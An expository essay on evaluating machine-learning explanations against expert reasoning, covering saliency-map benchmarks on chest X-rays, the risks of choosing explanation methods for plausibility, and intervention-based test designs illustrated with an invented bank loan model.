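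DeYoung and colleagues included random scores in ERASER, and some methods didn't beat them. The table gives AUPRC for word scores from plain gradients, attention and LIME. Attention is the weight the network gives each word when it combines the words. LIME alters the text many times and fits a simple model to the results.

| Dataset | Random | Attention | Gradients | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E (common-sense questions) | 0.594 | 0.606 | 0.585 | 0.544 |
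| FEVER (checking claims) | 0.244 | 0.235 | 0.232 | 0.291 |
| Film reviews | 0.259 | 0.417 | 0.385 | 0.280 |
| e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.357 | 0.395 | 0.416 | 0.513 |

LIME's highest score in the table, 0.544 on CoS-E, is below the random score for that dataset. The texts in CoS-E average only 28 tokens (words or word pieces), so even a random ranking soon reaches marked ones. Averaging these raw scores across datasets would hide this.

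### The human ceiling

A random score is a lower reference point. For an upper one, researchers use the human ceiling, the experts' score against one another.

CheXlocalize is a set of chest X-rays made for this purpose. Its test set contains 668 X-rays from 500 patients, with outlines of up to ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others outlined the same findings separately. Scoring the second group's outlines against the reference shows roughly what a machine would score if it matched the reference as closely as other radiologists do.

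Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Diagnosis*, used both reference points when they asked language models to locate nine of the findings.

| Who or what located the finding | Average hit rate |
|---|---|
| Radiologists | 80.1% |
| Grad-CAM on a network trained on chest X-rays | 59.9% |
| GPT-5 | 49.7% |
| GPT-4 | 39.1% |
| MedGemma, a medical language model | 17.7% |
| Random choice | 11.9% |

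GPT-5's score of 49.7% was a little over halfway between the score expected from random choice and the radiologists' score. MedGemma scored barely better than chance.

The comparison isn't perfectly fair. The language models chose one of 64 squares, and usually at least half of that square had to lie inside the reference outline, while the radiologists and Grad-CAM picked a single point. Gosai and colleagues also told the language models which finding was present, so those models were answering a question about the image rather than explaining their own decisions, and only the Grad-CAM figure is a score for a machine explanation.

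GPT-4's best results also show that beating the random baseline is weak evidence that a model has found anything in a particular image. GPT-4 located enlarged hearts 89.1% of the time, compared with 72.0% for GPT-5, but it did so by consistently choosing squares near the centre of the image. The heart is usually there, so a model could do the same without being given the X-ray.

### Moving the box

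A null control removes the part of an explanation that is supposed to carry the information and keeps everything else. Qiu applied this control to two saliency methods, class activation mapping (CAM) and Grad-CAM, which builds on it. A program drew a box from each saliency map and compared that box with a radiologist's. The box counted as a success if the overlap was at least 0.1, which is a loose standard.

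Qiu then made control boxes of the same size: one shifted from the original, one placed at random and one at the centre of the image. For each finding, the saliency method had to do significantly better than the best-performing control.

On ChestX-ray14, with one of the three networks tested, CAM succeeded on an average of 48% of boxes across eight findings, and on 37% of the controls, which were the boxes moved elsewhere. Grad-CAM succeeded on 53% and 36%. Each method's control score was therefore more than two-thirds of its original score. Qiu could learn nothing from one finding, an enlarged heart, because a box in a fixed position could succeed every time.

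| Whose boxes | Findings on which they beat the control |
|---|---|
| CAM and Grad-CAM on ChestX-ray14 | 2 to 4 of 7 |
| CAM and Grad-CAM on CheXlocalize | 2 or 3 of 7 to 10 |
| Radiologists on CheXlocalize | 4 to 7 of 7 or 8 |

The totals vary because Qiu left out any finding on which the control already had a near-perfect score. On one of the two overlap measures, Grad-CAM's average on CheXlocalize was slightly below its control's, but the difference was within the margin of error.

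The radiologists beat the control on at least half of the findings, so it was possible to beat, and the saliency methods' failures can't all be due to the test. But the ranges nearly overlap, and Qiu counted only findings that both groups of radiologists had marked, which made the radiologists' task somewhat easier.

A bank could run a similar control on text by moving each of the model's highlights elsewhere in the loan file without changing its length. If officers always write the decisive facts in the first paragraph, this would show how much of the score comes from simply highlighting that paragraph.

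### The same map, a different score

Qiu also changed the threshold the program used to turn a map into a box. The program normally kept everything above half of the map's range, which made the typical CAM box nearly six times as large as the radiologist's. Raising the threshold to 0.7 shrank the box to about twice the size of the radiologist's. The success rate rose from 53% to 59% at the loose standard but fell from 14% to 7% at a stricter one, an IoU of at least 0.5. (The 53% is higher than the 48% above because these figures count all 984 boxes equally.) Large boxes presumably do well at the stricter standard because some findings, such as enlarged hearts, are large.

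The rule for turning a mask into a box had a larger effect. A threshold often leaves several separate regions, from which the program must draw one box. Qiu tried three rules on CAM, Grad-CAM and PACE, a new method that multiplies a CAM map by a map of how unusual each image patch looks compared with the same patch in other patients. The table gives the success rate at an IoU of 0.1.

| The program draws the box around | CAM | Grad-CAM | PACE |
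|---|---|---|---|
| The largest patch | 52.7% | 56.9% | 63.6% |
| The patch with the highest value | 52.2% | 56.1% | 42.0% |
| Every patch | 50.7% | 55.7% | 44.0% |

PACE scores best of the three methods under the usual rule, which picks the largest patch, but worst under either of the other rules. PACE tends to produce several hot spots far apart, so the choice of patch matters much more than it does for the broad single blobs that CAM usually produces. Qiu deserves credit for reporting this about Qiu's own method. If only CAM and Grad-CAM had been tested, the rule would have seemed hardly to matter, because changing it shifts their scores by about two percentage points or less.

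### Why the human ceiling isn't an upper bound

An explanation can agree with two experts more than they agree with each other, so the experts' agreement is not a strict ceiling on its score. In the ten-word note, officer B marked "missed two payments" and "changed jobs". The two officers' F1 against each other is 0.60. The model's five words score 0.80 against officer A and 0.60 against officer B, an average of 0.70. This average is higher because the explanation combines words from both officers, not because it contains anything about lending that they missed.

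The ceiling also depends on whose record serves as the reference. When Qiu treated the three radiologists' outlines as predictions and measured IoU, the outlines scored better than the control on seven of eight findings. When Qiu swapped the two groups' roles, the number fell to four. Both groups had received the same instructions, but the three radiologists drew smaller outlines, typically about two-thirds the area of the other group's. A machine that drew large outlines could therefore match the reference more closely than these radiologists did without being any better at finding disease.

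Some ceilings are too high because of how researchers calculate them. For e-SNLI, DeYoung and colleagues compared each of three annotators with the majority vote of all three, which gave an average F1 of 0.80. Each annotator's own vote counted toward the majority, an advantage a machine doesn't have. A fairer method would leave out one annotator at a time and score both that annotator and the machine against the remaining two.

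More fundamentally, the reference is other experts' opinion. If they share a mistake, a more accurate outline would score below the human ceiling, and one that repeated the mistake could score above it. The ceiling shows how much these experts normally agree on this task, not how correct an explanation can be, let alone whether a high score reveals anything about the model.

### What to report with a score

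A reader needs enough detail to repeat the calculation. That includes who supplied the reference, what they had seen and how the researchers pooled their answers. It also includes the units, threshold, treatment of signs and measure. For saliency maps, the reader also needs the mask-to-box rule and the size of the machine's boxes relative to the experts'. If the researchers tuned any of these settings, they should have done so on cases other than the ones they scored.

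The evaluation should also state which cases were scored. DFKI's catalogue repeats a recommendation to score only predictions that are correct and confident, so that the model's mistakes don't count against the explanation method. This makes sense for comparing methods, but the bank would also want to know what the explanations look like when the model is wrong. Sen and colleagues note that research on overlap tends to ignore those cases. The simplest solution is to report their results separately.

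With invented figures, a bank's report might read:

Three officers highlighted their reasons for refusing 150 applicants before seeing any output from the model. The model also refused all 150. We report separately on the 50 files where it disagreed with the officers. To compare its explanations with the officers' highlights, we added up the scores of the pieces of each word, ignored scores that favoured lending, and kept the highest-scoring words, as many as the officer had marked. The explanations had a mean token F1 of 0.62 against individual officers (95% interval 0.58 to 0.66). Officers scored 0.70 against one another. Words chosen at random scored 0.31, and the model's own phrases, moved elsewhere in the file, scored 0.45.

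The last two sentences show that the model's phrases score 0.17 higher than their own displaced copies and 0.08 lower than the officers' agreement with one another. Without these comparisons, a reader would probably take 0.62 as a measure of how good the explanations are.

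## When agreement rewards explanations that only look familiar

Suppose the bank scores three explanation methods against its officers' highlights and gets 0.62, 0.55 and 0.41. All three methods explain the same model, which relied on the same facts each time, so the differences in score come from the methods. The top score alone is not a good reason to adopt the first method, because that method may simply be the best at making the model's reasoning look like a loan officer's.

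### The argument in steps

1. An explanation of a model's decision should describe how the model reached it.
2. A model can reach decisions through features that no expert uses.
3. When it does, an accurate explanation names those features and agrees poorly with experts, while an explanation that names the experts' features agrees well.
4. Therefore, choosing explanation methods for their agreement with experts can favour methods that hide what the model does.

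Jacovi and Goldberg made most of this argument in 2020. They argued that faithfulness tests should not use human answer keys, because people need to interpret a model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones. An answer key reflects what the model should have done, so using one biases the evaluation toward that behavior. They didn't object to measuring plausibility, as long as researchers called it that.

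In the May 2025 revision of *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, which first appeared in 2023, Weina Jin, Xiaoxiao Li and Ghassan Hamarneh argue that researchers should stop using plausibility to choose or train explanation methods at all. They compare explanations to peer reviewers and opposition parties, whose role is to find fault. In their view, rewarding plausibility favors explanations that make a model look good over those that reveal its faults.

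Premise 2 is hard to dispute. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, give an extreme demonstration with an untrained VGG-16, a standard image network. With random weights, it classified 0.1% of ordinary photographs correctly. After they altered each photograph, too slightly for people to see, to push the network towards the right answer, it classified 99.96% correctly. A trained copy managed 72% on the unaltered photographs. An explanation that outlined the dog in a photograph would not show what the untrained network was responding to. Nobody would deploy such a network, but a model that relies on postcode or a scanner mark has the same problem in a milder form.

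To test premise 3, Wang and Wang needed a model whose correct explanation nobody disputes. They used a linear model that multiplies each pixel of a handwritten digit by a weight and adds up the results, so each pixel's contribution is that product. This explanation scored 100% in the pointing game. They then gave the pixel in the top left corner a weight that made it the largest contributor to every digit's score. All ten scores rose by the same amount, so the model's decisions didn't change and its accuracy stayed at 79.51%, but the pointing game score fell to zero.

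That result is less damaging than it sounds, because the corner pixel never helps the model choose a 7 over a 1. Someone asking about that choice could reasonably ignore the pixel. Wang and Wang's case would be stronger if the pixel had affected the decisions. Still, the explanation got no credit even though it described the scores exactly.

Selecting explanation methods by their agreement with experts can favour the wrong ones, but it does not always do so. If the model relies on the same features as the experts, the most faithful method will also look plausible, and selecting by agreement does little harm. However, the bank wants explanations largely because it doesn't know whether the model relies on those features.

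### Improving the model or only its explanations

An agreement score can rise because the model has changed or because only its explanations have changed. If the bank retrains its model to rely on missed payments instead of postcode and keeps the same explanation method, the explanations will agree more with the officers because the model now works more as they do. Jin and colleagues accept this kind of training, often called "right for the right reasons", as long as the model's decisions improve at least as fast as its explanations.

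If the bank instead keeps its model and switches to an explanation method with a higher score, only the presentation improves. Jin and colleagues compare an explanation method to a telescope, which should show what is there without creating it. They count picking the best-scoring method from a list as a change to the presentation, even though it involves no training.

For example, a fixed model might be right on 80 of 100 loan files. Officers might find 60% of its explanations plausible with one explanation method and 90% with another. If each rate is the same whether the model is right or wrong, finding an explanation plausible doesn't help officers tell whether the model is right.

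| | 60% plausible | 90% plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Right decision, plausible explanation | 48 | 72 |
| Right decision, implausible explanation | 32 | 8 |
| Wrong decision, plausible explanation | 12 | 18 |
| Wrong decision, implausible explanation | 8 | 2 |

Jin and colleagues call a plausible explanation of a wrong decision a misleading explanation. The second method raises the number of misleading explanations from 12 to 18, although the model makes the same 20 mistakes. Only two of those mistakes, down from eight, now come with an odd explanation that might make an officer look again.

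With the first method, an officer who rechecked every file with an implausible explanation would have read 40 files to find eight mistakes, the same rate as picking files at random. Neither method helps officers tell right decisions from wrong ones, and the second only gives them fewer reasons to hesitate.

Whether this makes the final decisions worse depends on how good the officers are. Suppose they accept the model's decision when the explanation looks plausible and otherwise decide for themselves. Then

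team accuracy = a × m + (1 − a) × h

where a is the share of decisions they accept, m is the model's accuracy and h is their own. If the officers are right 70% of the time, the team's accuracy rises from 0.76 with the first method to 0.79 with the second. The method with more misleading explanations produces better decisions, because it makes officers defer to a model that is better than they are. If the officers are right 90% of the time, accuracy falls from 0.84 to 0.81.

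In every case, the team's accuracy lies between the model's and the officers'. Jin and colleagues prove that this must happen whenever plausibility is unrelated to correctness, so the team can't be more accurate than the better of the two. The bank would do at least as well if it dropped the explanations and let whichever is more accurate decide.

Officers and the model together can outperform either alone if officers find the explanations plausible more often when the model is right. Suppose they find the explanation plausible for 90% of the model's right decisions but only 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 files, they accept 72 right decisions and 6 wrong ones, and decide the remaining 22 themselves. At 70% accuracy, they get about 15 of those right, for a total of 87. This is probably optimistic because it assumes that the files the model gets wrong are no harder than average for the officers.

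The gain comes from the gap between 90% and 30%, which an average agreement score doesn't measure. Some researchers recommend calculating the score only on correct predictions, but that leaves out half of the comparison.

### Evidence from neurosurgeons

The harm in this example arises only if plausible explanations make people more likely to accept a decision and plausibility is a poor indicator of whether that decision is right.

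Jin and colleagues analysed data from 35 neurosurgeons, who each classified brain tumours on 25 MRI scans as high-grade or low-grade. For each scan, the doctors gave their own grade, saw a model's grade with a heatmap, and then gave a final answer. They also rated from 0 to 10 how closely the highlighted area matched their clinical judgement. The rating averaged 6.45 for the 649 decisions in which the doctor's final answer agreed with the model's, and 3.82 for the 95 in which it didn't.

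This is a large difference, but it doesn't prove the heatmaps persuaded anyone. With only two possible grades, a doctor who ignored the model would still often agree with it. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this and argue it probably makes the measured difference too small. More seriously, the cause could run the other way, because a doctor who thinks the model's grade is wrong may rate its heatmap lower for that reason. Jin and colleagues adjusted for how easy each scan was, but they didn't vary the heatmaps at random.

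The heatmaps also had little effect on accuracy in that experiment. The doctors were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the model's grade, and 88.5% with both the grade and the heatmap. The difference between the last two figures wasn't statistically significant.

On the second assumption, Jin and colleagues compared 16 explanation methods on a similar tumour-grading task. They measured plausibility as the share of the highlighting that fell inside the tumour outline, and found that methods with higher average plausibility also produced more misleading explanations. Some of this correlation is almost automatic, because a method that highlights the tumour more often will usually also do so more often when the model is wrong.

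The assumption that plausibility is unrelated to prediction quality may be too strong. Jin and colleagues report that one of their earlier studies found no significant difference in plausibility between correct and incorrect predictions on two medical tasks. Another found correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4 between plausibility and the quality of the model's predictions. A bank would therefore need to measure the relationship for its own model and explanation method.

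### Looking in the right place

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) ran a much larger test. They trained two networks on ChestX-ray14 and tested them on other images from the same source and on X-rays from Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions, each about whether one X-ray showed one finding. When the networks reported a finding, they were wrong 47% to 66% of the time, so there were many errors to detect.

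For each decision, the researchers measured how strongly the saliency map concentrated on the chest:

E = share of the attribution inside the chest region / share of the image that the region covers

If the chest covers half the image and receives 80% of the attribution, E is 1.6. If attribution is spread evenly over the whole image, E is 1. The main question was whether E helps identify wrong reports once the network's confidence is known. Confidence meant how far the output was above the cutoff for reporting a finding and how little it changed when the image was mirrored.

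The table gives results for one of the networks, DenseNet-121. In the first two rows, 0.5 means a measure separates right reports from wrong ones no better than chance, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

| | Training hospital | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the cutoff alone | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| Concentration on the chest (E) alone | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Change from adding E to both confidence measures | +0.002 | −0.009 | −0.023 |

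The changes for the other network were all below 0.005, and the margins of error rule out a gain above 0.011 for either network at any site. These results cover only the findings the networks reported, about 11,000 to 12,000 per network, rather than all 303,768 decisions.

E looks somewhat useful in Hanoi, but adding it there made error detection worse. Among reports with similar confidence, those whose maps concentrated more on the chest were slightly more often wrong at the training hospital but more often right in Hanoi. A rule fitted at the training hospital therefore used E in the wrong direction in Hanoi. Chapagai and colleagues think much of this reversal came from differences in which findings the network reported at each hospital.

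The explanation for the weak results is convincing. A confident false alarm comes from strong evidence for a disease, and that evidence is in the chest, as it is when the disease is real.

However, E is a crude measure of plausibility, and it doesn't compare the map with an expert's reasons. A map that highlighted the heart to explain a collapsed lung would get a perfect score. With DenseNet-121, fewer than 3% of reported findings had a map that was less concentrated on the chest than an even spread would be, so there were few odd maps for E to detect. Comparing the map with a radiologist's outline of the specific finding might work better, but a false alarm has no lesion to outline, so there is no reference for the errors this comparison is supposed to catch.

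The study also had no human readers, so a radiologist might notice something in the maps that E doesn't capture. E did prove useful when the researchers refitted their rule with labelled cases from Stanford. The rule then helped find diseases that the networks had missed, with gains of 0.030 and 0.052.

### Models that supply their own reasons

A saliency method at least starts from the model's calculations. Some models instead learn to give reasons with their answers, and training can make those reasons look familiar without changing what determines the answer.

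*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) shows how a misleading explanation could match human highlights in a model with two parts. The first part selects words from a text, and the second decides from those words alone. The selected words seem to be a faithful explanation because the second part receives nothing else. Suppose developers train the first part to imitate human highlights, and it is given a review by someone who found a film about the history of Iran interesting and was "disappointed" only by its length. The first part could reach a negative verdict because of the word "Iran", then pass on "disappointed", which leads the second part to the same verdict. A person would also have highlighted "disappointed", so the explanation would score well and conceal the prejudice.

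Selected words can also carry information through their position. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate program to guess such models' decisions from only the positions of the selected words. For one design, it guessed 69% of decisions correctly on film reviews, where chance was 50%, and 41% on news topics, where chance was 25%. They point out that this doesn't prove the models used the positions, but nothing in the training prevents it.

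Language models can explain their own answers in ordinary prose. *From Plausible to Actionable*, a July 2026 position paper by Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, describes these self-explanations as highly plausible but questionably faithful. Developers train these models to give coherent, helpful answers, and the models tend to agree with their users, so their explanations usually match what people expect. But a model writes its explanation by the same process as its answer and has no separate access to how it produced that answer. Asking for an explanation may also change the answer.

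Herrewijnen and colleagues cite experiments from 2025 and 2026 in which people often found a model's explanation of a wrong answer persuasive. They also note that expertise matters, because a doctor may spot faulty reasoning behind technical terms that impress a patient. The bank should therefore not rely on customers' ratings to judge whether a self-explanation is sound.

Researchers have found it harder to measure whether self-explanations are faithful. The usual test is to delete the words an explanation names, but the results are hard to interpret here because language models may still predict a text's sentiment after researchers remove every word that expresses it. Herrewijnen and colleagues say this could be evidence that the explanations are unfaithful, but they also see it as a reason to distrust the test, since the model may rely instead on what it learned in training.

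Both readings are possible if the bank's language model cites missed payments as the reason for refusing an applicant, but still refuses after the bank deletes them from the file. The model may have relied on postcode all along, or it may have based the second refusal on something new in the altered file. Repeating the test helps only partly. A language model can give different answers to the same file, and even deleting a comma can change the answer, so the bank would need many runs to separate the effect of the missed payments from noise.

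The evidence that self-explanations persuade people is therefore stronger than the evidence about whether they are faithful. High agreement with expert reasons adds almost no evidence of faithfulness, because a model trained on human writing can imitate those reasons regardless of how it reached its decision.

Herrewijnen and colleagues prefer that people treat self-explanations as arguments to assess rather than as accounts of what the model did. This makes sense for a doctor who makes the final diagnosis and can check the argument against the patient's results. But they also say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and they don't fully reconcile the two positions.

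### Why human knowledge is still necessary

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, prove a result that seems to favour the opposite side. An explanation that comes only from the model can help people predict the model's answers. But once people have seen an answer, the explanation can't help them judge whether it is right unless they know something about the subject. The proof assumes that the model already gives the best answer it can, so its explanation contains no unused clue to a better one.

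In their example, an alien who can't read human language has to sort articles by topic. If an explanation highlights "basketball", the alien learns that the model connects this string of symbols with the sports category, but still can't tell whether the article is about sport.

People can use their knowledge to spot two signs that a model's decision may be wrong. The model may use a feature that shouldn't matter at all, as when it predicts reoffending from a defendant's race. Or a feature may affect the decision in the wrong direction, as when a loan model treats missed payments as a sign of reliability.

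This reply is strong. Jin and colleagues want explanations to expose a model's mistakes, and explanations can't do that if nobody may compare them with human reasons. Jin and colleagues partly accept the point, since they allow plausibility as a means of finding errors and reject it only as a goal. But the proof concerns what officers need to know when they read an explanation, not how the bank should choose the method that produces it. Officers can use their knowledge to catch a mistake only if the method can produce explanations that they will find strange.

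Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment with 242 people, who predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 from age and education. Participants saw an invented model's prediction and which of the two features it had supposedly relied on. For one group, the researchers replaced the feature names with "A" and "B" to remove any useful intuitions. That group agreed with the model 70.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the group that saw the real names.

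The researchers then looked at 70 people in the second group who believed that education matters more than age and that both raise income. When the prediction fitted those beliefs, they agreed with it 90.7% of the time if the explanation highlighted education and 83.6% of the time if it highlighted age. The predictions were the same, so the explanation caused the difference. The effect is modest, but it is cleaner evidence that familiar explanations persuade people than the neurosurgeons' ratings are.

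The experiment therefore supports both sides. People used their knowledge to assess explanations, as Chen and colleagues say they must. But the researchers measured agreement, not accuracy, so we can't tell whether that knowledge helped anyone spot an error. A model whose explanations always cited education would have received more agreement without being any better.

### Agreement as a check on the model

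If the bank already trusts its explanation method for other reasons, low agreement with the officers is valuable evidence about the model. When an attribution gives postcode a high score, the bank can look for a fault before the model refuses more applicants. Wang and Wang say that explanations should reveal such mismatches between a model and people's prior knowledge. The highlights can also narrow down the repair because, as Jacovi and Goldberg note, a developer can see whether the model relied on the wrong part of the input or misused the right part.

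Explanation methods detect these faults unreliably. Jin and colleagues describe a study by Adebayo and colleagues in which the methods were only sometimes reliable at identifying spurious signals in five image tasks. They also describe a test by Sun and colleagues on detecting enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, in which only two of six methods were good at revealing a known spurious signal. High agreement is therefore weak evidence that a model is free of such faults, because the method may have missed them.

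Choosing an explanation method because it agrees with experts makes this worse. In the earlier example, when the bank switched methods, the number of wrong decisions with an implausible explanation fell from eight to two. The model was no better, but a developer looking for faults would have had fewer signs of them.

Disagreement can also mean that the experts have missed something. Chen and colleagues discuss a model for detecting fake hotel reviews that gave weight to the word "Chicago". People who invent a review tend to leave out specific details such as the neighbourhood, so mentioning the place carries some information about whether the writer stayed there. The word also mattered because the fake reviews in that dataset were all about Chicago hotels. At one point, Chen and colleagues use it as an example of a feature that people would rightly reject. An expert who rejected it would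 be right that it might fail in another city, but would overlook a real clue about how people lie.

### What users ask for

Some researchers reject premise 1, at least for certain users. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) argues that people may gain more from explanations that fit their situation and use familiar patterns of reasoning than from an exact account of the algorithm. Users in its study could not understand technical explanations, even correct ones. They wanted concrete examples connected to patient care and never asked how the algorithm worked. The paper concludes that strict fidelity to the algorithm gives people the wrong kind of understanding, though it acknowledges that a more flexible approach risks inaccurate or invented explanations.

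The users' wishes are a good reason to change how explanations present information, but not to accept inaccurate ones. A nurse may not care how an attribution method works but still want to know that a warning depended on the patient's ward.

Dembinsky and colleagues also keep plausibility among the properties of a good explanation, partly because it makes explanations easier to accept and interpret. Their definition is broader than agreement with an expert's highlights. It includes the expectation that a method gives different explanations for different outputs, which even a strict critic would probably want to keep.

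Familiar features make an explanation easier to follow, but Jin and colleagues show that they aren't essential. In their example of a model that tells bees from flies, a highlighted patch that people wouldn't have chosen means little until a caption describes the feature inside it. The caption doesn't improve the patch's agreement with a human outline. The bank could similarly explain the model's use of postcode by saying that it raised the applicant's risk because of where they live. Officers would understand this immediately and be alarmed by it.

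### When the expert's reason is the rule

In some settings, the expert's reason is also the required one. A bank's policy or the law may allow loan refusals only on certain grounds. Chen and colleagues observe that auditors want to know whether a model's behaviour conforms to laws and regulations, which is different from whether its predictions are accurate. In these settings, the written rule is the right reference standard. If a model refuses people because of their postcode, low agreement with the rule correctly counts against it, even if postcode predicts default very well.

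An audit of this kind still needs faithful explanations. If the bank had picked its explanation method because its explanations agreed with the policy, a model that relied on postcode could pass the audit. Applicants would also find it harder to appeal. Jacovi and Goldberg describe people who use an explanation to dispute a decision, by arguing that the model ignored something important or drew the wrong conclusion from what it used. An applicant who is told that missed payments led to the rejection, when the model relied on postcode, will spend the appeal arguing about the payments.

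The reply is strongest where the explanation is a justification that someone else will check and adopt. If an officer must find lawful grounds in the file before signing a refusal, the decision rests on those grounds, and the model's explanation is only a source of suggestions. A student learning from a model's worked diagnosis needs sound medical reasoning more than a description of the network. In both cases, comparing the explanation with expert reasons measures something that matters in its own right.

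Even then, the reason has to apply to more than one case. If a bank tells an applicant that it refused the loan because of two missed payments, but lends to similar applicants with two missed payments in another postcode, the stated reason isn't the rule it follows. Each refusal letter could match a loan officer's reasoning, and the bank would still be treating people differently because of where they live.

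## Evaluation designs that use expert logic safely

A bank can still use its officers' reasons to evaluate a model, as long as it has separate evidence of what the model does. To get that evidence, the bank has to change something, such as the facts in a file or the model's training data, and measure the effect.

### Test faithfulness first, then read the agreement

A two-stage test checks whether the model relies on the same evidence as the officers. The first stage tests the explanation by changing the model's inputs, without using any human reasons. Suppose the model puts an applicant's risk at 40%, and the explanation lists missed payments and debt. When the bank changes both to ordinary values, the estimate falls to 16%. When it changes facts the explanation omits, two at a time, the estimate moves by only 4 points on average. The bank decides in advance how large the gap between these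 effects must be for the explanation to pass, then repeats the test on several hundred files.

In the second stage, the bank compares the explanations with the officers' reasons.

| | Agrees with the officers | Disagrees with the officers |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes the intervention test** | The model relies on the officers' evidence in these files, but may combine it wrongly | The model relies on something else, which could be a fault, a real clue the officers missed, or a fact they use without reporting it |
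| **Fails the intervention test** | The explanation looks right but doesn't describe the model, so the bank should discard it | Nothing follows about the model, and the bank needs a better explanation method |

Both cells in the left column would score well on agreement alone, which is the problem the familiarity objection describes. The top right cell is often the most useful because it gives the bank something to investigate.

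Interventions can also mislead, for example when either of two facts would produce the same estimate on its own, or when an altered file is unlike anything in the training data. Using several kinds of intervention helps. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) masks parts of an image, suppresses shortcut features inside the network and amplifies task-relevant features to see whether each change affects performance.

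Comparing explanation methods is easier than intervening, but it gives weaker evidence. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) presents a visual tool that shows three attribution methods beside rules extracted from the same model. They tried it on German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loan applicants. All three methods and the rules linked savings below 100 marks to bad credit risk. For other instalment plans, the attribution methods agreed with one another but the rules indicated the opposite effect, so an analyst would know to look more closely.

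Kathirgamanathan and colleagues warn that agreement between methods doesn't show that a model is correct or fair. It doesn't show that the explanations are faithful either, since the methods could share a flaw. The German Credit model was only 75.67% accurate, and about 70% of applicants in that dataset are good risks, so approving everyone would have been nearly as accurate.

Three specialists then tried the tool on weather data. All three agreed that they could identify the features behind a prediction, but only one agreed with the statement "I understand why the model made this prediction". The tool's last step, in which experts use what they find to improve the data or the rules, is still untested.

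### Turn the expert's rule into test cases

Sometimes the bank cares less about what an explanation cites than about whether the model follows a particular rule. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) test this directly in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*. They first check that the model is accurate overall. Then they use expert knowledge to build a set of cases that a model can get right only if it has learned one element of the rule, and measure the model's accuracy on that set.

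One of their examples is an invented welfare benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. An applicant must meet six conditions. One is being of pension age (60 for women, 65 for men). Another requires the applicant to live less than 50 miles from the hospital if the spouse is an in-patient, and at least 50 miles away if the spouse is an out-patient. To test one condition, the researchers generate applicants who meet the other five and vary only the facts that determine whether they meet the condition being tested.

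Steging, Renooij and Verheij, in *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, report these accuracies for small neural networks:

| Training data | Ordinary cases | Age condition | Distance condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary cases | 98.97% | 52.14% | 50.05% |
| 50,000 ordinary cases | 99.80% | 60.22% | 64.44% |
| 2,400 cases, ineligible applicants failing one condition each | 96.13% | 86.40% | 85.77% |
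| 50,000 cases of the same kind | 99.64% | 98.51% | 97.17% |

The network in the first row looks nearly perfect but does little better than chance on two of the six conditions. Ineligible applicants in the ordinary data almost always failed several conditions at once, so a model that applied only four of the six could score 98.95%. Changing the training data so that each ineligible applicant failed just one condition largely fixed the problem.

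The researchers also checked whether SHAP would have revealed the fault. With 2,400 ordinary cases it did, because SHAP gave patient type and distance little or no weight. With 50,000, SHAP gave both facts high scores, although the network still got more than a third of the distance cases wrong. The network used the right facts but had not learned how they combine. SHAP's scores would have agreed well with an expert's list of relevant facts, which is why we can infer so little about the model's rule from the top left cell of the earlier table.

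The second experiment used Dutch tort law, which determines when someone must pay for damage they caused. The researchers reduced the law to ten yes-or-no facts, giving 1,024 possible cases. They trained networks on samples that covered about 35% of these cases. Accuracy was 98% to 99% on ordinary cases and 91% to 94% on cases that isolated imputability, meaning whether the act can be attributed to the person. But the right answer was "yes" in 87.5% of the imputability cases, so a network that always output "yes" would have been nearly as accurate on them.

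Steging and colleagues report that one network wrongly found a duty to pay in 87.5% of the cases where the act was not imputable. If the reported accuracies are right, this figure is too high, because they allow an error rate of at most 45% to 70% in these cases, depending on the network. Even at 45%, a network with excellent overall accuracy would have got nearly half of these cases wrong.

Both experiments used artificial cases with a complete, known rule. A bank's written policy may come close to that, but an officer's account of their own rule usually won't, and any mistakes in it would end up in the test's answer key. Passing the test shows only that the model behaves as the rule requires on the tested cases. It doesn't show how the model works, or reveal that the model relies on postcode if nobody tested for that.

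*Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2025) extends the approach to language models, using generated puzzles about witnesses. Alice says that the train is late, Bob says that Alice is lying, and further witnesses may each accuse the previous one of lying. In such a chain, Alice is believable if the number of witnesses is odd. A program can keep producing new names and longer chains, so a model can't have memorised the answers. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are too old for their mistakes to be good evidence about current models.

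### Plant a false cue

To learn whether explanations help people catch a faulty model, researchers can build one with a known fault. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of training images. They then confirmed by intervention that the model had picked up the cue:

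spurious score = share of images that switch to the planted class when someone adds the cue

They calculated this score only on images that lacked the cue and that the model had put in another class. A model that scored above 0.85 counted as relying on the cue, and a model that scored below 0.1 for every cue and class counted as normal.

Next, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one group about possible false cues and told the other nothing. These are the median ratings for a model that relied on a cue:

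| What participants saw | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 3 | 3 |
| The most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| The importance of named concepts | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had been warned and who saw scores for named concepts, which could include the cue itself, rejected the faulty model. The other explanations helped a little. Among people who weren't warned, those who saw saliency maps gave the normal model a 4 and the faulty one a 3, but a 3 probably wouldn't stop a bank from using a model.

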